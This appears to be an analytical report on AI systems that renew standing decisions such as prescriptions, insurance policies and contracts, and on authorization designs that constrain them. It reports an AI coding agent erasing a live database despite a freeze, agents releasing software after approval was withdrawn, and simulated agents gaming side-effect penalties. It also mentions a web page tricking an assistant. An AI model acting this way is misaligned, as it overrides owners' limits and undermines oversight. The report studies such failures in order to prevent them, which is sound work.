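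In many states, the software checked each household as a whole. When it couldn't renew one member, the state sent a form covering everyone, and if nobody returned it, everyone lost coverage. John would have lost his coverage because nobody returned a form that was needed only for Maria. Children were especially at risk because states usually set higher income limits for them than for adults.

In September 2023, CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* reported that 30 states had the problem and that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage. In its later review, GAO counted 29 states and about 420,000 people. States had reinstated all of these people by January 2024. One of the 29 states had corrected the error before anyone lost coverage.

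CMS ordered states to pause the affected terminations, restore coverage from the date it had ended, and fix their systems. If a state couldn't quickly work out which members of a household the error had affected, it had to reinstate the whole household. Until the software worked, states could have staff check households by hand, suspend renewal checks, or extend people's coverage for up to 12 months. Some states were still checking individuals by hand in April 2024. Restoring coverage retroactively could help people with unpaid bills, but it couldn't undo the effects of missed care.

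This was a small share of the people states disenrolled in the first year and a half, who numbered roughly 27 million according to a 2025 GAO report. But nobody had caught the error earlier, partly because some states believed they were following the rules. Illinois officials told GAO that they had not understood federal guidance to require a separate check for each person, so the state had programmed its system to check households.

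A ban on starting new decisions would not have prevented any of this, because the software only let existing coverage end. Under federal rules, though, ending coverage counts as a decision. A state must give at least 10 days' notice and offer a hearing, and people who lose coverage for not returning a form have 90 days to send it in without reapplying. Someone also has to decide what happens when people don't respond. A family that ignored its mail kept its coverage during the pandemic but could lose it after April 2023.

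Always renewing in doubtful cases would not fully solve the problem either. GAO describes a defect in California's system that delayed the removal of about 175,000 people who should have left the program.

### Choosing which decisions lapse

An AI that judges each case for itself has far more control than the Medicaid software, which applied a fixed rule to everyone. Suppose an AI renews a company's 20 supplier contracts each year and may let any of them lapse. Each contract can either continue or lapse, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, and only one of them continues every contract. The AI could let 19 lapse and leave the company dependent on a single supplier, without signing a contract with anyone new.

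Repeated renewals add a choice of when to end each contract. Over four years, each of the 20 contracts can end at any of four renewal dates or continue past them all, which gives 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible combinations.

These numbers measure how much the AI could control, but most of the outcomes might be harmless. An AI that had to renew every contract whose price rose by less than 5% would have almost no discretion, because the facts would determine the outcome. The AI also has less power if people can renew without it, as a patient in Utah can by going to her own doctor.

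Problems can arise with only two decisions. Naproxen can damage the stomach, so doctors often prescribe omeprazole with it as protection. Both drugs are on Utah's list. If an AI renews the naproxen and lets the omeprazole lapse, the patient ends up on a treatment that no doctor chose. Checking each renewal separately would not reveal the problem.

The simplest way to prevent the AI from ending decisions by not renewing them is to require it to hand any decision it wouldn't renew to a person. The AI still influences which decisions people look at, but a person decides whether each of those decisions stops.

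For this to work, the decision has to stay in force while the case waits for a human, because otherwise a slow reply would end it. Medicaid similarly requires states to keep covering people who have returned their forms and documents until the state finds them ineligible. This would be dangerous for some decisions. A patient who reports signs of internal bleeding, for example, shouldn't receive another month of blood thinners while waiting for a physician to review the case. Whether a decision stays in force during the wait should therefore depend on whether wrongly continuing it would be worse than wrongly stopping it.

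Doctronic's agreement comes close to this rule, since the AI must send clinical doubts to a physician. But a failed label check leads only to technical support, so a patient could run out of medicine because of a blurry photograph, without any clinician deciding that she should stop.

The main drawback of escalation is the human time it takes. Doctronic's AI already escalated more than a quarter of its early cases, and a rule that it escalate every failed request could take much more time. By Nonalgorithmic's figures for January through September, if clinicians had to handle every request the AI didn't complete, they would have had more than 1,700 cases, nearly three for each request it completed, though not all of them would need a full review. A company that pays for each referral still has a reason to make its AI renew more readily.

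A company could save time by making the AI either renew all 20 contracts or escalate all 20. That would cut the AI's options from about a million to two, but one doubtful contract would hold up 19 good ones. The household error in Medicaid bundled people in the same way, and an unanswered form ended coverage for the whole household. Written criteria for each lapse would avoid bundling and need little human time. But if the criteria are wrong, the software will repeat the mistake in every case they cover.

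### What doing nothing means

Research on side effects in AI has run into a similar problem. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted an AI agent to complete a task without needlessly disrupting its surroundings. They gave it a total reward at each step of

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here, r is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t. The function d measures how far the resulting state is from a baseline state, s′, and β sets the weight given to that difference. The baseline represents what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The researchers compared three of the several ways to define it in small simulated worlds.

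One possible baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carried a dish toward a hungry customer. With this baseline and two of the three measures of disruption, the agent took the dish off the belt to keep the customer from eating it, which would have been an irreversible change. A renewal system with this baseline might keep a patient on a drug after her doctor had stopped it, since stopping would be a change from the starting state.

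Another option is to compare the world with how it would be if the agent had never done anything. In one test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With several versions of the penalty, the agent removed the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Similarly, an AI that had kept a forgotten insurance policy from lapsing might later cancel it, to match a world in which nobody had renewed it.

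The third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing from that point on, and it avoided both failures. The agent also has to look ahead, because a vase on a belt may not break until several steps later. A lapse can have delayed effects too, since a patient may have a few weeks of pills left.

For renewals, however, doing nothing from now on usually means a lapse. With this baseline, the AI would receive no penalty for letting a patient's blood thinner run out, and some versions of the penalty would count the renewal as the disruption.

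Krakovna and colleagues illustrated a related weakness with an AI driving a car on a winding road. If the AI does nothing, the car crashes. The AI is therefore not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, a badly chosen renewal could look harmless because the patient would have been even worse off with no drug. The researchers suggested following the road as a better baseline, but noted that it is hard to define such a baseline for every kind of task.

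For renewals, continuing a decision means doing what the person who made it expected to happen next. With lisinopril, that is supplying another month of tablets, while with ketorolac it is stopping after five days. The AI can follow this rule only if the person recorded how long the arrangement was supposed to last.

Later researchers have not agreed on a single baseline. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed all three baselines and warned that stepwise inaction can cause harm in any task where a sudden interruption is dangerous. They also argued that an AI should sometimes undo its own actions. For example, a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it afterwards. Reversing an old change is riskier because people may have made plans around it. By that reasoning, an AI that renewed a lease by mistake should correct it in the first week, but correcting it after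 three years is riskier because the tenant may have settled there.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction, partly because it guarantees that an agent is never penalized for not acting. That guarantee suits a robot moving around fragile objects, but not a system whose main job is to keep things going.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also uses a world without the agent for comparison, but it compares how good the outcomes are for people instead of how similar the two worlds look. It defines performance as detrimental if its expected value is lower than it would have been with no agent deployed. People still act in the world without the agent, so if a clinic would have renewed a patient's blood thinner prescription without the AI, an AI that lets the prescription lapse has made her worse off.

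This fits renewals better, but it requires estimating what people would have done. It also averages over everything the agent does, so an AI that helped thousands of patients could score well while wrongly letting a few prescriptions lapse. Marklund and colleagues reserve the word "catastrophic" for much larger losses, in which an agent undoes the benefits of past human activity. An AI in charge of enough standing decisions could cause such a loss just by failing to renew them.

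## How software holds an AI agent to a standing permission

An AI assistant told to renew an insurance policy and never buy a new one may still be able to buy one. In July 2025, SaaStr was building an app on the platform Replit and had repeatedly told the AI coding agent to freeze all changes. The agent still ran a command that erased a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, attributes this to a design in which the freeze was only an instruction and the agent had a credential that reached the live database.

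Software outside the model can enforce the limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a separate program, the custodian, that holds the credentials, checks the permission and carries out the operation it allows. The insurance assistant would ask the custodian to renew a policy, and the custodian would apply fixed rules before paying. If a malicious web page tricked the assistant into requesting a different policy, the custodian would reject the request. The limit holds even when the model misreads its instructions, as long as the assistant can reach the insurer only through the custodian.

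### The renewal check

For continuation-only authority, the custodian could run this check at every renewal:

1. Load the original decision as the person recorded it.
2. Confirm that nobody has revoked it and that it has not expired.
3. Match the proposed renewal against it on all six features: person, action, amount, purpose, duration and conditions.
4. Recheck the facts that the person listed as conditions.
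5. Issue a permission for this renewal only, which works once and expires within minutes.
6. Carry out the renewal and record what the software checked.
7. If any check fails, do not renew. Escalate to a person.

The software first loads the original decision rather than the latest renewal, because the renewal may already contain a mistake. Doctronic's system can repeat such a mistake when a patient photographs the bottle from the AI's own last renewal.

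Revoking a permission is harder than it looks because, as *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out, a credential may already have created another one or started a queued job that never checks the original again. If the homeowner cancels the standing permission on Monday, a payment that the assistant scheduled on Sunday may still go through. The software therefore has to track everything started under each permission.

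*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) offers a way to automate the matching. Its system, Conleash, describes each request by the data it takes in, where the output goes, how sensitive the data are and what effects it has. A request passes if it falls within the user's earlier consent in all four respects. This works well for limiting access, but a renewal needs a stricter test. Half a dose of a drug falls within permission for a full dose, yet it is a different treatment. A renewal has to match the original decision exactly, except where the person set a tolerance.

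The lecture slides show how to make the permission in step 5 narrow. Software computes a digest, a short code that changes if the content changes, and ties the approval to it. The approval lasts 15 minutes and can be used once. In one exercise, a tool has approval to publish grades for 120 students, but one score changes before it publishes them. The digest no longer matches, so the tool must stop and prepare a new request. A renewal system can issue equally narrow permissions under the standing permission instead of asking a person each time.

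The record in step 6 also lets the software count renewals. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a call may be valid as the first step of a task but invalid as the fiftieth, and it includes the execution count among the facts to check. Utah would need such a counter to enforce a limit on AI renewals per prescription.

The last step is the hardest to apply to renewals, because a refusal can cause a lapse. The slides warn developers never to treat an operator's unavailability as implied permission. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, also recommends refusal as the default, but it allows exceptions where stopping would do more harm than continuing. Renewing a blood thinner for a patient who depends on it may be one such exception.

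### AgentBound's two levels of permission

Most permission systems assume that a person is present when a session starts. Nobody is present when an assistant runs once a year to renew a policy, and the owner's rules may have changed since the last run. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a framework, AgentBound, that deals with this by splitting the permission in two.

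The owner signs a standing delegation, which names the agent and sets the most it may do, how often it runs and a hard expiry date. At the start of each cycle, the software uses this document to create a task delegation with its own identifier, a narrower scope and a short life. Nobody can use the standing delegation itself to act, and a stolen task delegation soon becomes useless.

Before the assistant renews the homeowner's insurance, the software fetches the newest version of the homeowner's rules, which Kaul and colleagues call a constitution. If in March the homeowner lowers the largest premium increase allowed without approval from 5% to 3%, the next renewal will follow the new limit without anyone reauthorizing the assistant.

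AgentBound then gets three judgments on the proposed action. The delegation determines whether the agent may do this kind of thing at all, and the constitution determines whether the owner would want it now. The third judgment comes from a "site action contract", which describes what the action does on the website concerned, including whether anyone can reverse it. Each judgment is permit, review or deny, and AgentBound applies the strictest. In an example from the paper, an advertising agent proposes to launch a campaign, which the delegation permits but the constitution marks for review, so a human must approve it. Human approval can satisfy a review, but it can't override a denial by the delegation.

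The agent and the AgentBound service both sign a receipt that identifies the versions of the rules they used. An auditor can later use it to rerun the decision and confirm that the result is the same. For a long chain of renewals, the receipt is more useful than an ordinary log because the rules may change between the first renewal and the tenth.

Kaul and colleagues have not yet shown that any of this works in practice. They designed a benchmark to measure how often the system decides correctly and how many violations get through, but they report no results. Bühler (2025), in *AgentBound*, reports results for a different system with the same name. It generated access rules from the source code of 296 popular servers that connect AI agents to outside tools, with 80.9% accuracy, but these results don't cover standing delegations.

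By itself, the design also doesn't limit an agent to renewals. A standing delegation sets a maximum scope, and if that scope is "home insurance up to $2,000 a year", the agent can switch insurers every year. To prevent that, the owner would have to write the original decision into the delegation or the constitution.

### State-bound authorization and changes in the agent

By the fifth renewal, the assistant may have a new model, new tools and four years of stored notes, but still have the same name and account. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, argue that a permission should not automatically pass to the changed agent. In their scheme, a grant sets out from the start the most the agent may ever be permitted to do, which of those permissions are active at first, and a "transition envelope", which lists the kinds of change after which the grant remains valid.

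They group the changes that matter into six overlapping classes. The examples here apply them to the insurance assistant:

| Class of change | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The developer replaces the model | Reassess the agent, and continue only if the grant allows this change |
| Capability | The assistant gains a tool for buying policies | Recalculate what it may do |
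| Delegation | It passes the payment to a second agent | Give the second agent only what that subtask needs |
| Task or phase | It moves from reading the renewal terms to paying | Apply a separate check before the new phase |
| Trust context | It saves text from an email as a lasting instruction | Track the text's origin, and review before high-impact actions |
| Enforcement | Someone turns off the payment log | Stop until someone outside the agent's control authorizes the change |

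A change outside the envelope suspends the grant before the next action, even if that action is well within the ceiling. If the homeowner's grant covers only one provider's models, switching to another provider suspends it, and the assistant can't make even a routine renewal until the homeowner issues a new grant.

If the grant survives, the system works out what the agent may do now:

P_t = P_t^prop ∩ B

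Here B is the ceiling, P_t^prop is the authority proposed at time t, and P_t is the part of that proposal inside the ceiling, which the agent gets. Suppose the ceiling covers reading policy documents, renewing one policy and paying its insurer. If the assistant proposes to renew that policy, pay the insurer and buy a second policy, it gets authority for only the first two.

The agent can always give up authority. It can regain or increase its authority only by meeting conditions in the grant, such as passing tests, and never beyond the grant's ceiling. Zhang and Zhang insist on these limits because an agent often produces the evidence that it has performed well. If an agent can meet every condition on its own, the only safe assumption is that it will reach the ceiling. A record of 20 flawless renewals might therefore help persuade a person to issue a broader grant, but it should never broaden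 the grant automatically.

The paper proves that an agent's actions stay within ceilings that users have set, provided that a monitor sees every protected action, never underestimates what an action will do, and can't be altered by the agent. The proof doesn't establish that an action serves the user's intent. The paper also doesn't measure how often real agents change in ways that matter, or how often the scheme would interrupt harmless work. This is a serious gap, because it is difficult to decide how much an agent may change before its permission is suspended. An assistant that saves a note about a homeowner's new phone number has changed, and a system that suspended permission after every such change would soon be useless.

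### Authority that depends on current evidence

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* adds a way for authority to shrink and recover as the evidence about an agent changes. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if it passes two tests:

Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, X_t)

Here X_t is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A test report can be valid, meaning genuine and up to date, but describe conditions that no longer hold. Physicians agreed with 91% of Doctronic's early renewals on first review. If the company replaced its model, that figure would still be accurate for the old model, but under this design it could not by itself justify the new model's authority.

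The software works out which claims the remaining evidence supports, such as "this agent trades safely by itself", and applies the owner's policy to decide what the agent may do. Whenever the result changes, a version number called the epoch goes up by one. Each approved action carries the epoch of its approval, so an enforcement point can recognize an approval from before the change.

The prototype was a trading agent connected to a simulated broker, with 48 tests of its trading rules. In one test, the market moved outside the conditions in which the agent had been evaluated. The model, tools, credentials and the owner's ceiling of $30,000 per order stayed the same, but the software cut the maximum order from $10,000 to $1,000 and removed permission to trade live, so the agent could only propose orders. When the market returned to normal, the software restored the agent's authority. Changing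 a dashboard's color theme did not affect the agent's authority.

In another test, the software approved an order in epoch 1, but the order reached the gateway after the epoch had moved to 2. The gateway refused it and made no calls to the broker. Recalculating the agent's authority took about 3.6 microseconds on average, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, although this timing came from a separate security configuration, not the trading system.

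Two owners can also reach different decisions from the same evidence. After the same market change, a cautious policy allowed proposals of up to $1,000, while a more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. The evidence alone doesn't determine how much authority an agent should have, so a person still has to choose the policy.

The tests show that the software follows its rules in one simulated setting. They did not cover a real broker, an agent that learns while it works, or an agent that loses authority because it has started to behave badly. The design also depends on someone listing the facts that each piece of evidence relies on. If nobody recorded that an evaluation assumed normal markets, a crash would not reduce the agent's authority.

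### The gap between checking a permission and using it

A permission can change after the software checks it and before the agent uses it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. For example, an agent reads an approval to release a program and prepares the release, and then the owner withdraws the approval. The program hasn't changed, so a check of its version still passes and the release goes out.

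In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested coding agents in cases where the owner had withdrawn approval for a software release. When the release service checked only the software, three models made 12 releases after the owner had withdrawn approval. When the service also checked the approval in the same step as the release, no unapproved releases went out. In 11 of 12 such runs, the agent instead published to a staging site, which it had separate approval to use.

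Telling a model the rule is not enough. In another experiment, Santos-Grueiro told five models to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held, and then altered one of these partway through the task. The table shows how often each model went on to complete the task without authority:

| Model | No signal | With a notice of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
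| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. The models couldn't see some of the changes, so the first column partly measures missing information rather than disobedience. Even when a model could have discovered the change by looking again, it often didn't. The stronger models followed the rule almost perfectly once they knew about the change, which is a good reason to send notices. A notice can still arrive too late, so the service also has to check.

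Checking again just before acting leaves less time for something to change. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for web-browsing agents in *Atomicity for Agents*, and cut the gap between check and action from seconds to about a tenth of a second. An earlier paper, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), was the first study of this problem in agents built on language models. Its three countermeasures together reduced vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%.

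A recheck can't completely close the gap between checking an approval and making the change. In Santos-Grueiro's tests with separate approval and ticket services, rereading both services caught approvals that the owner had already withdrawn but missed those withdrawn just after the recheck. Closing the gap within one service requires the check and the change to happen as a single indivisible step. When two organizations are involved, the approving one can issue a single-use reservation that expires quickly. The reservation may remain usable after a withdrawal, but only until it expires.

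For a yearly insurance renewal, a gap of a tenth of a second between checking the permission and paying hardly matters, but a queue can make the gap much longer. If the assistant checks the permission on December 1 and schedules the payment for December 31, the payment will go out even if the homeowner cancels the permission in between. The software should therefore check the permission when it sends the payment.

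### Approving a whole pattern at once

With a standing permission, a reviewer approves a pattern of actions once, and later actions that match it go ahead without another approval. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), calls these approvals persistent trust grants. AWS considers them useful for routine work but warns that they shift human judgment to when the reviewer grants the permission. The reviewer has to foresee everything the pattern might allow.

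The guidance recommends limiting each grant to a specific command, parameter shape or resource. People should be able to audit and revoke grants, and riskier operations should either need reconfirmation at set intervals or not qualify for a grant at all. The guidance advises against wildcard grants, which approve every future operation of a given type and so effectively remove human oversight of those operations.

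A pattern can admit new decisions without being a wildcard. Compare three instructions that the homeowner might give:

- Renew this policy with the same cover if the premium rises by less than 5%.
- Renew my home insurance with the same insurer for under $2,000.
- Buy home insurance for under $2,000.

Only the first is a true continuation. The second lets the assistant drop flood cover or raise the amount the homeowner must pay on each claim, even though it sounds like a continuation. If 40 policies on the market cost less than $2,000, the third lets the assistant choose any of them, including 39 that the homeowner didn't pick. The custodian would approve all of these purchases, and the records would show perfect compliance.

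Software can also store a looser pattern than the one a person approved. Santos-Grueiro reviewed 17 security flaws that the makers of three AI agent products had fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, and in the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it. In OpenClaw, one of the three products, a user could choose "Allow Always" for one exact command, and the product would then allow the same program to run with different arguments. This is like approving the renewal of one insurance policy and having the assistant record permission to use the insurer's website. Thirteen of the 17 flaws were in OpenClaw, so the review doesn't show how common the problem is in other products.

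Stricter patterns send more cases back to people. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that too many approval requests lead to fatigue and to broad "remember my approval" grants. The homeowner might start with the first instruction, grow tired of approving 6% increases, and switch to the third. A better response would be to raise the tolerance to 8% and leave the rest of the pattern unchanged.

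### What the check cannot verify

All of these methods compare an action with something a person wrote down earlier. They can confirm that the permission is genuine and current and that the action matches it, but not that the permission is still a good idea. Bucci and colleagues use the term "ghost execution" for cases in which the credential is valid and the policy check passes, but the original purpose no longer applies. For example, if the homeowner sells the house and forgets about the standing permission, a renewal could still pass every step of the check.

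A condition that the homeowner must still own the house would prevent that mistake, but only if somebody thought to add it beforehand. Santos-Grueiro gives a machine-checked counterexample in which a service checks its policy at the right moment and still allows a forbidden action because the policy is incomplete.

Step 2 has a similar weakness, because it treats a permission that nobody has revoked as one that the owner still wants. Bucci and colleagues argue that systems should also check whether the person behind a permission can still revoke or redirect it, a check that current standards do not specify. A homeowner with advancing dementia may no longer understand what the assistant is renewing, but the permission would pass step 2 every year because nobody had revoked it.

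## When the reasons for the original decision no longer hold

A renewal can match the original decision exactly and still be a mistake. Suppose a doctor prescribes lisinopril to a 36-year-old woman with high blood pressure. Her kidneys are healthy, she isn't pregnant and she takes no other medicines. The first seven renewals cause no problems. At the eighth, the drug, dose, purpose and instructions haven't changed, but she is six weeks pregnant and doesn't know it. Lisinopril can seriously harm a fetus, so a doctor who knew she was pregnant would stop prescribing it.

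At every renewal, Doctronic's AI checks whether some of the reasons for the original prescription still hold by interviewing the patient and searching Surescripts. Most of these checks depend on what the patient knows and remembers to mention.

The AI could check other premises if it had access to the right records. Her clinic may have a blood test showing that her kidneys have got worse, or a note from last month with an instruction to stop the drug.

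Some reasons for a decision are never recorded. A doctor might prescribe omeprazole to protect a patient's stomach while she takes naproxen, but write down only the drug and the dose. When she stops the naproxen, she no longer needs the omeprazole, but nothing in her file links the two. The next clinician may be reluctant to stop a drug without knowing why she takes it, so the prescription can continue.

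### A model of failing premises

A simple model shows how quickly premises can fail over a renewal chain. Suppose a decision depends on n premises, which fail independently at constant rates r1, r2, and so on up to rn. The chance that all of them still hold after time t is

P(t) = exp(−(r1 + r2 + … + rn) t)

The rates at which a decision's premises stop being true add up, so a decision with many fairly reliable premises can go out of date as fast as one with a single unreliable premise.

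Renewals happen at intervals, so it is easier to calculate in quarters. If a decision rests on five premises, each with a 3% chance of failing in any quarter, the chance that all five still hold after one quarter is 0.97^5, or about 86%. After eight quarters it is 0.97^40, or about 30%.

Now suppose each renewal includes a check that catches 90% of new failures, and a person then corrects the decision so that all five premises hold again. Each premise then has only a 0.3% chance per quarter of failing undetected, so the chance of no undetected failure in eight quarters is 0.997^40, or about 89%.

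| Quarters | All five premises hold, with no corrections | No undetected failure, with 90% caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 99% |
| 4 | 54% | 94% |
| 8 | 30% | 89% |
| 20 | 5% | 74% |

The safety argument in the first section assumed that if one renewal is sound, the next will be too. In this model, that is only very likely, even with good checks, and the small chance of failure at each renewal adds up over a long chain.

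The 3% is made up, and the result depends heavily on it. At 1% per quarter, there would be a 67% chance that all five premises still held after eight quarters. The model also doesn't estimate the chance that a decision is wrong, because a decision can still be right after some of its reasons no longer hold. If a doctor chose lisinopril partly because it was the cheapest option, a price rise makes that premise stale without making the drug unsafe.

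### Failures that come together or stay hidden

The formula assumes that premises fail independently, but one event often affects several of them. A week in hospital can damage a patient's kidneys, start her on two new drugs and stop a third. If the five premises always failed together, with the same 3% chance per quarter, they would all survive eight quarters 78% of the time instead of 30%. Such failures can also be easier to catch, because a single question about hospital stays could reveal them all, but if the patient forgets to mention the stay, the AI may miss all five.

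Failures can also be correlated across patients. When a regulator publishes a new warning about a drug, a premise behind their prescriptions can fail for thousands of patients on the same day. The average risk to each patient may be no higher than in the simple model, but an AI that doesn't know about the warning will make the same mistake for all of them. Months of earlier good results wouldn't have revealed the danger.

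It also matters whether later checks can catch a failure that an earlier one missed. If every renewal gives a new 90% chance of catching it, most missed failures last only one extra quarter, and the chance that an undetected failure remains after the eighth check is under 2%. If the check misses the same failure every time, that chance is 11%. Asking the patient again often won't help, because someone who can't feel her kidneys getting worse in March probably won't feel it in June either.

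A premise that nobody wrote down is worse still. Suppose there is a sixth premise with the same 3% failure rate and no check. It has a 22% chance of failing within eight quarters, twice the 11% chance of an undetected failure among the other five combined. Checks that caught 99% of failures among those five would cut the 11% to about 1% but leave the 22% unchanged. Finding the missing premise would therefore do more good than improving the checks on the others.

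### What a dispensing record can't show

In Utah, critics of the Doctronic pilot pointed out that its AI worked without patients' full medical records. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined what difference this makes. Unlike Surescripts, an electronic health record from a patient's regular clinic may show whether the drug still suits her:

| Premise | What a health record might show | Why it matters for a renewal |
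|---|---|---|
| Her kidneys can clear the drug | A blood test with a high creatinine level | Metformin and some blood-pressure drugs can build up in the body |
| Her diagnosis hasn't changed | A new diagnosis of bipolar disorder | Some common antidepressants may no longer be suitable |
| She isn't pregnant | A recent pregnancy | Some drugs can harm a fetus |
| The dose is still right | Blood pressure falling from visit to visit | The treatment may now be lowering it too far |
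| No doctor has stopped the drug | A note from a recent visit or hospital stay | The old prescription may still look active |

The last example is especially awkward for continuation-only authority because a person has already ended the original decision. When a doctor tells a patient to stop taking a drug, the pharmacy may not hear about it. If the patient misunderstood, or still has the old bottle and wants more, the name, drug and dose on her refill request will all match the prescription, so the AI would approve it.

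The doctor who made the original decision might notice the mistake, but only if she knew about the renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic doesn't alert primary care doctors when its AI renews a prescription. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder, says the company leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, but sends its refill data to Surescripts, where connected record systems can retrieve it. Unless the patient tells her, the doctor would therefore have to look up the patient's medication history to find out about the renewal.

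The office acknowledges that the missing information matters, because long-term records are most useful in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot is for. Whether a dose is still appropriate depends on what has changed since the last visit, and the office accepts that neither a Surescripts search nor one conversation with an AI reliably reveals those changes.

### Three options and a mild requirement

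The office considered three ways to deal with the gap.

Option A would require Doctronic to have better information before renewing a prescription. Doctronic could renew only if it could retrieve the patient's record from another provider through a recognized exchange network, or if the patient agreed to a free video appointment with one of the company's clinicians. After the appointment, Doctronic would keep its own record for the patient.

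Option B would require Doctronic to recommend record access or the free appointment on the patient's first or second visit. If the patient refused, the company would record the reason, such as privacy concerns or not having a doctor, and the AI could still renew the prescription.

Option C would leave the pilot as it was.

The office chose Option B, mainly because it thought Option A would exclude too many people for a modest gain in safety. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. National estimates range from about 10% to 25%.

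These figures probably overstate how many people Option A would exclude. A person without a doctor could still get a renewal by accepting the free appointment, so the rule would exclude only those who refused the appointment and whose records Doctronic couldn't retrieve. Some people would refuse, and a patient who runs out of medicine because of a paperwork rule may come to harm. But the office doesn't estimate how many would refuse.

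The office also argues that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a full record would matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. The same memorandum weakens this argument by proposing to require recent blood tests before the AI renews some blood thinners and the blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone, all of which are on the list. Physician review in phase one doesn't make up for the lack of a full record either. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the 97% approval rate measures whether physicians found renewals appropriate given what the AI had collected. When the first physician didn't approve a renewal, it was usually because they wanted more information.

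The office's best argument is that pharmacists, and doctors working through a queue of requests, often renew prescriptions with no more information than the AI has. The office adds that telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients whose records they have never seen. Requiring Doctronic to have full records would therefore hold the AI to a higher standard than several human services meet.

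This is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't show that the standard is safe. The office admits it has little national data on how closely clinicians review each renewal. And a doctor in a queue-based clinic can usually open the patient's chart if something looks odd, while Doctronic's AI may not have a chart to open.

Option B is an improvement, but it helps least for the patients whose risk may be highest. A patient who declines both offers gets the same renewal as under Option C. She may have declined because she has no doctor, in which case nobody is keeping track of her treatment. The recommendation is also due only on the first or second visit. A record the AI retrieves once can go out of date, so the AI would need to check it again at later renewals.

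Slides from the State of Utah list "improved EHR and continuity of care requirements" among changes to the pilot, so the state appears to have adopted some version of the proposal.

### Drugs that human prescribers forget to stop

Human prescribers often continue drugs longer than they should. In *Drug Coverage Policy and Legacy Prescribing*, Con, Thrasher and Tejani (2026) define legacy prescribing as continuing a drug meant for a fixed term indefinitely, without strong evidence that it helps in the long run. The first prescription may have been reasonable.

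Antidepressants are a common example, and many of them are on Utah's list. A course for one episode of depression usually lasts at most 12 months, according to *Structured Online Support to Inform and Assist Antidepressant Deprescribing in Primary Care*, the protocol for a trial of an online tool to help people stop taking antidepressants. It cites data showing that 46% of people who start an antidepressant continue past the recommended period. Some will have good reasons, such as repeated episodes, so the share who continue by mistake is lower than 46%.

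Patients can keep taking drugs they started in hospital long after the crisis that led to them has passed. *Incidence and duration of hospital-initiated opioids, benzodiazepines and antipsychotics*, a retrospective cohort study, followed patients who first received these drugs in hospital. More than six months later, about 21% of those on benzodiazepines (a group of sedatives), over a tenth of those on opioids and over a third of those on antipsychotics were still taking them. The researchers also looked at why patients were taking the drugs. They found that 83% of benzodiazepine prescribing and 76% of opioid prescribing was inappropriate, so good reasons for long treatment explain only a minority of these cases.

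*Prevalence and Duration of Use of Medicines Recommended for Short-Term Use*, an Australian study, found a similar pattern in care homes. It tracked the medicines that residents received over one year. A quarter of those who received risperidone, benzodiazepines or proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid, got enough for continuous use all year. The recommended maximums were 12 weeks for risperidone, four weeks for benzodiazepines and eight weeks for proton pump inhibitors. The study measured supply, so some residents may not have taken everything they received.

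These studies cover different drugs and patients, so their percentages can't be combined into one failure rate. Utah's pilot excludes opioids and benzodiazepines, but it includes antidepressants and omeprazole, a proton pump inhibitor. An AI could easily continue either for too long. In *Prescribing practices for proton pump inhibitors among primary care physicians in England*, Plehhova, Wray and colleagues (2025) found 77,356 patients on continuous treatment with proton pump inhibitors at 62 practices, or about 1,250 per practice. Many of these patients may need the treatment. Some of the researchers worked for Reckitt, which sells a rival heartburn remedy.

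Payment rules can also encourage long-term use. Con and colleagues compared the coverage rules for 286 drugs in British Columbia's public plan with recommended treatment periods. The plan allowed indefinite coverage for 55 of them even though they were recommended only for a limited time. The researchers had no data on what doctors prescribed, so they couldn't show that the rules caused overuse. But indefinite coverage did remove one occasion when somebody would have had to ask whether treatment should continue.

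The broadest estimate comes from the Department of Health and Social Care's *Good for you, good for us, good for everybody* (2021), a government-commissioned review led by Keith Ridge, then England's chief pharmaceutical officer. The reviewers analyzed primary care data, commissioned research, and consulted clinicians and patients, including through 16 focus groups and 20 in-depth interviews. They estimated that at least 10% of prescription items in primary care in England, or about 110 million a year, need not have been issued. Repeat prescriptions make up around three-quarters of all items.

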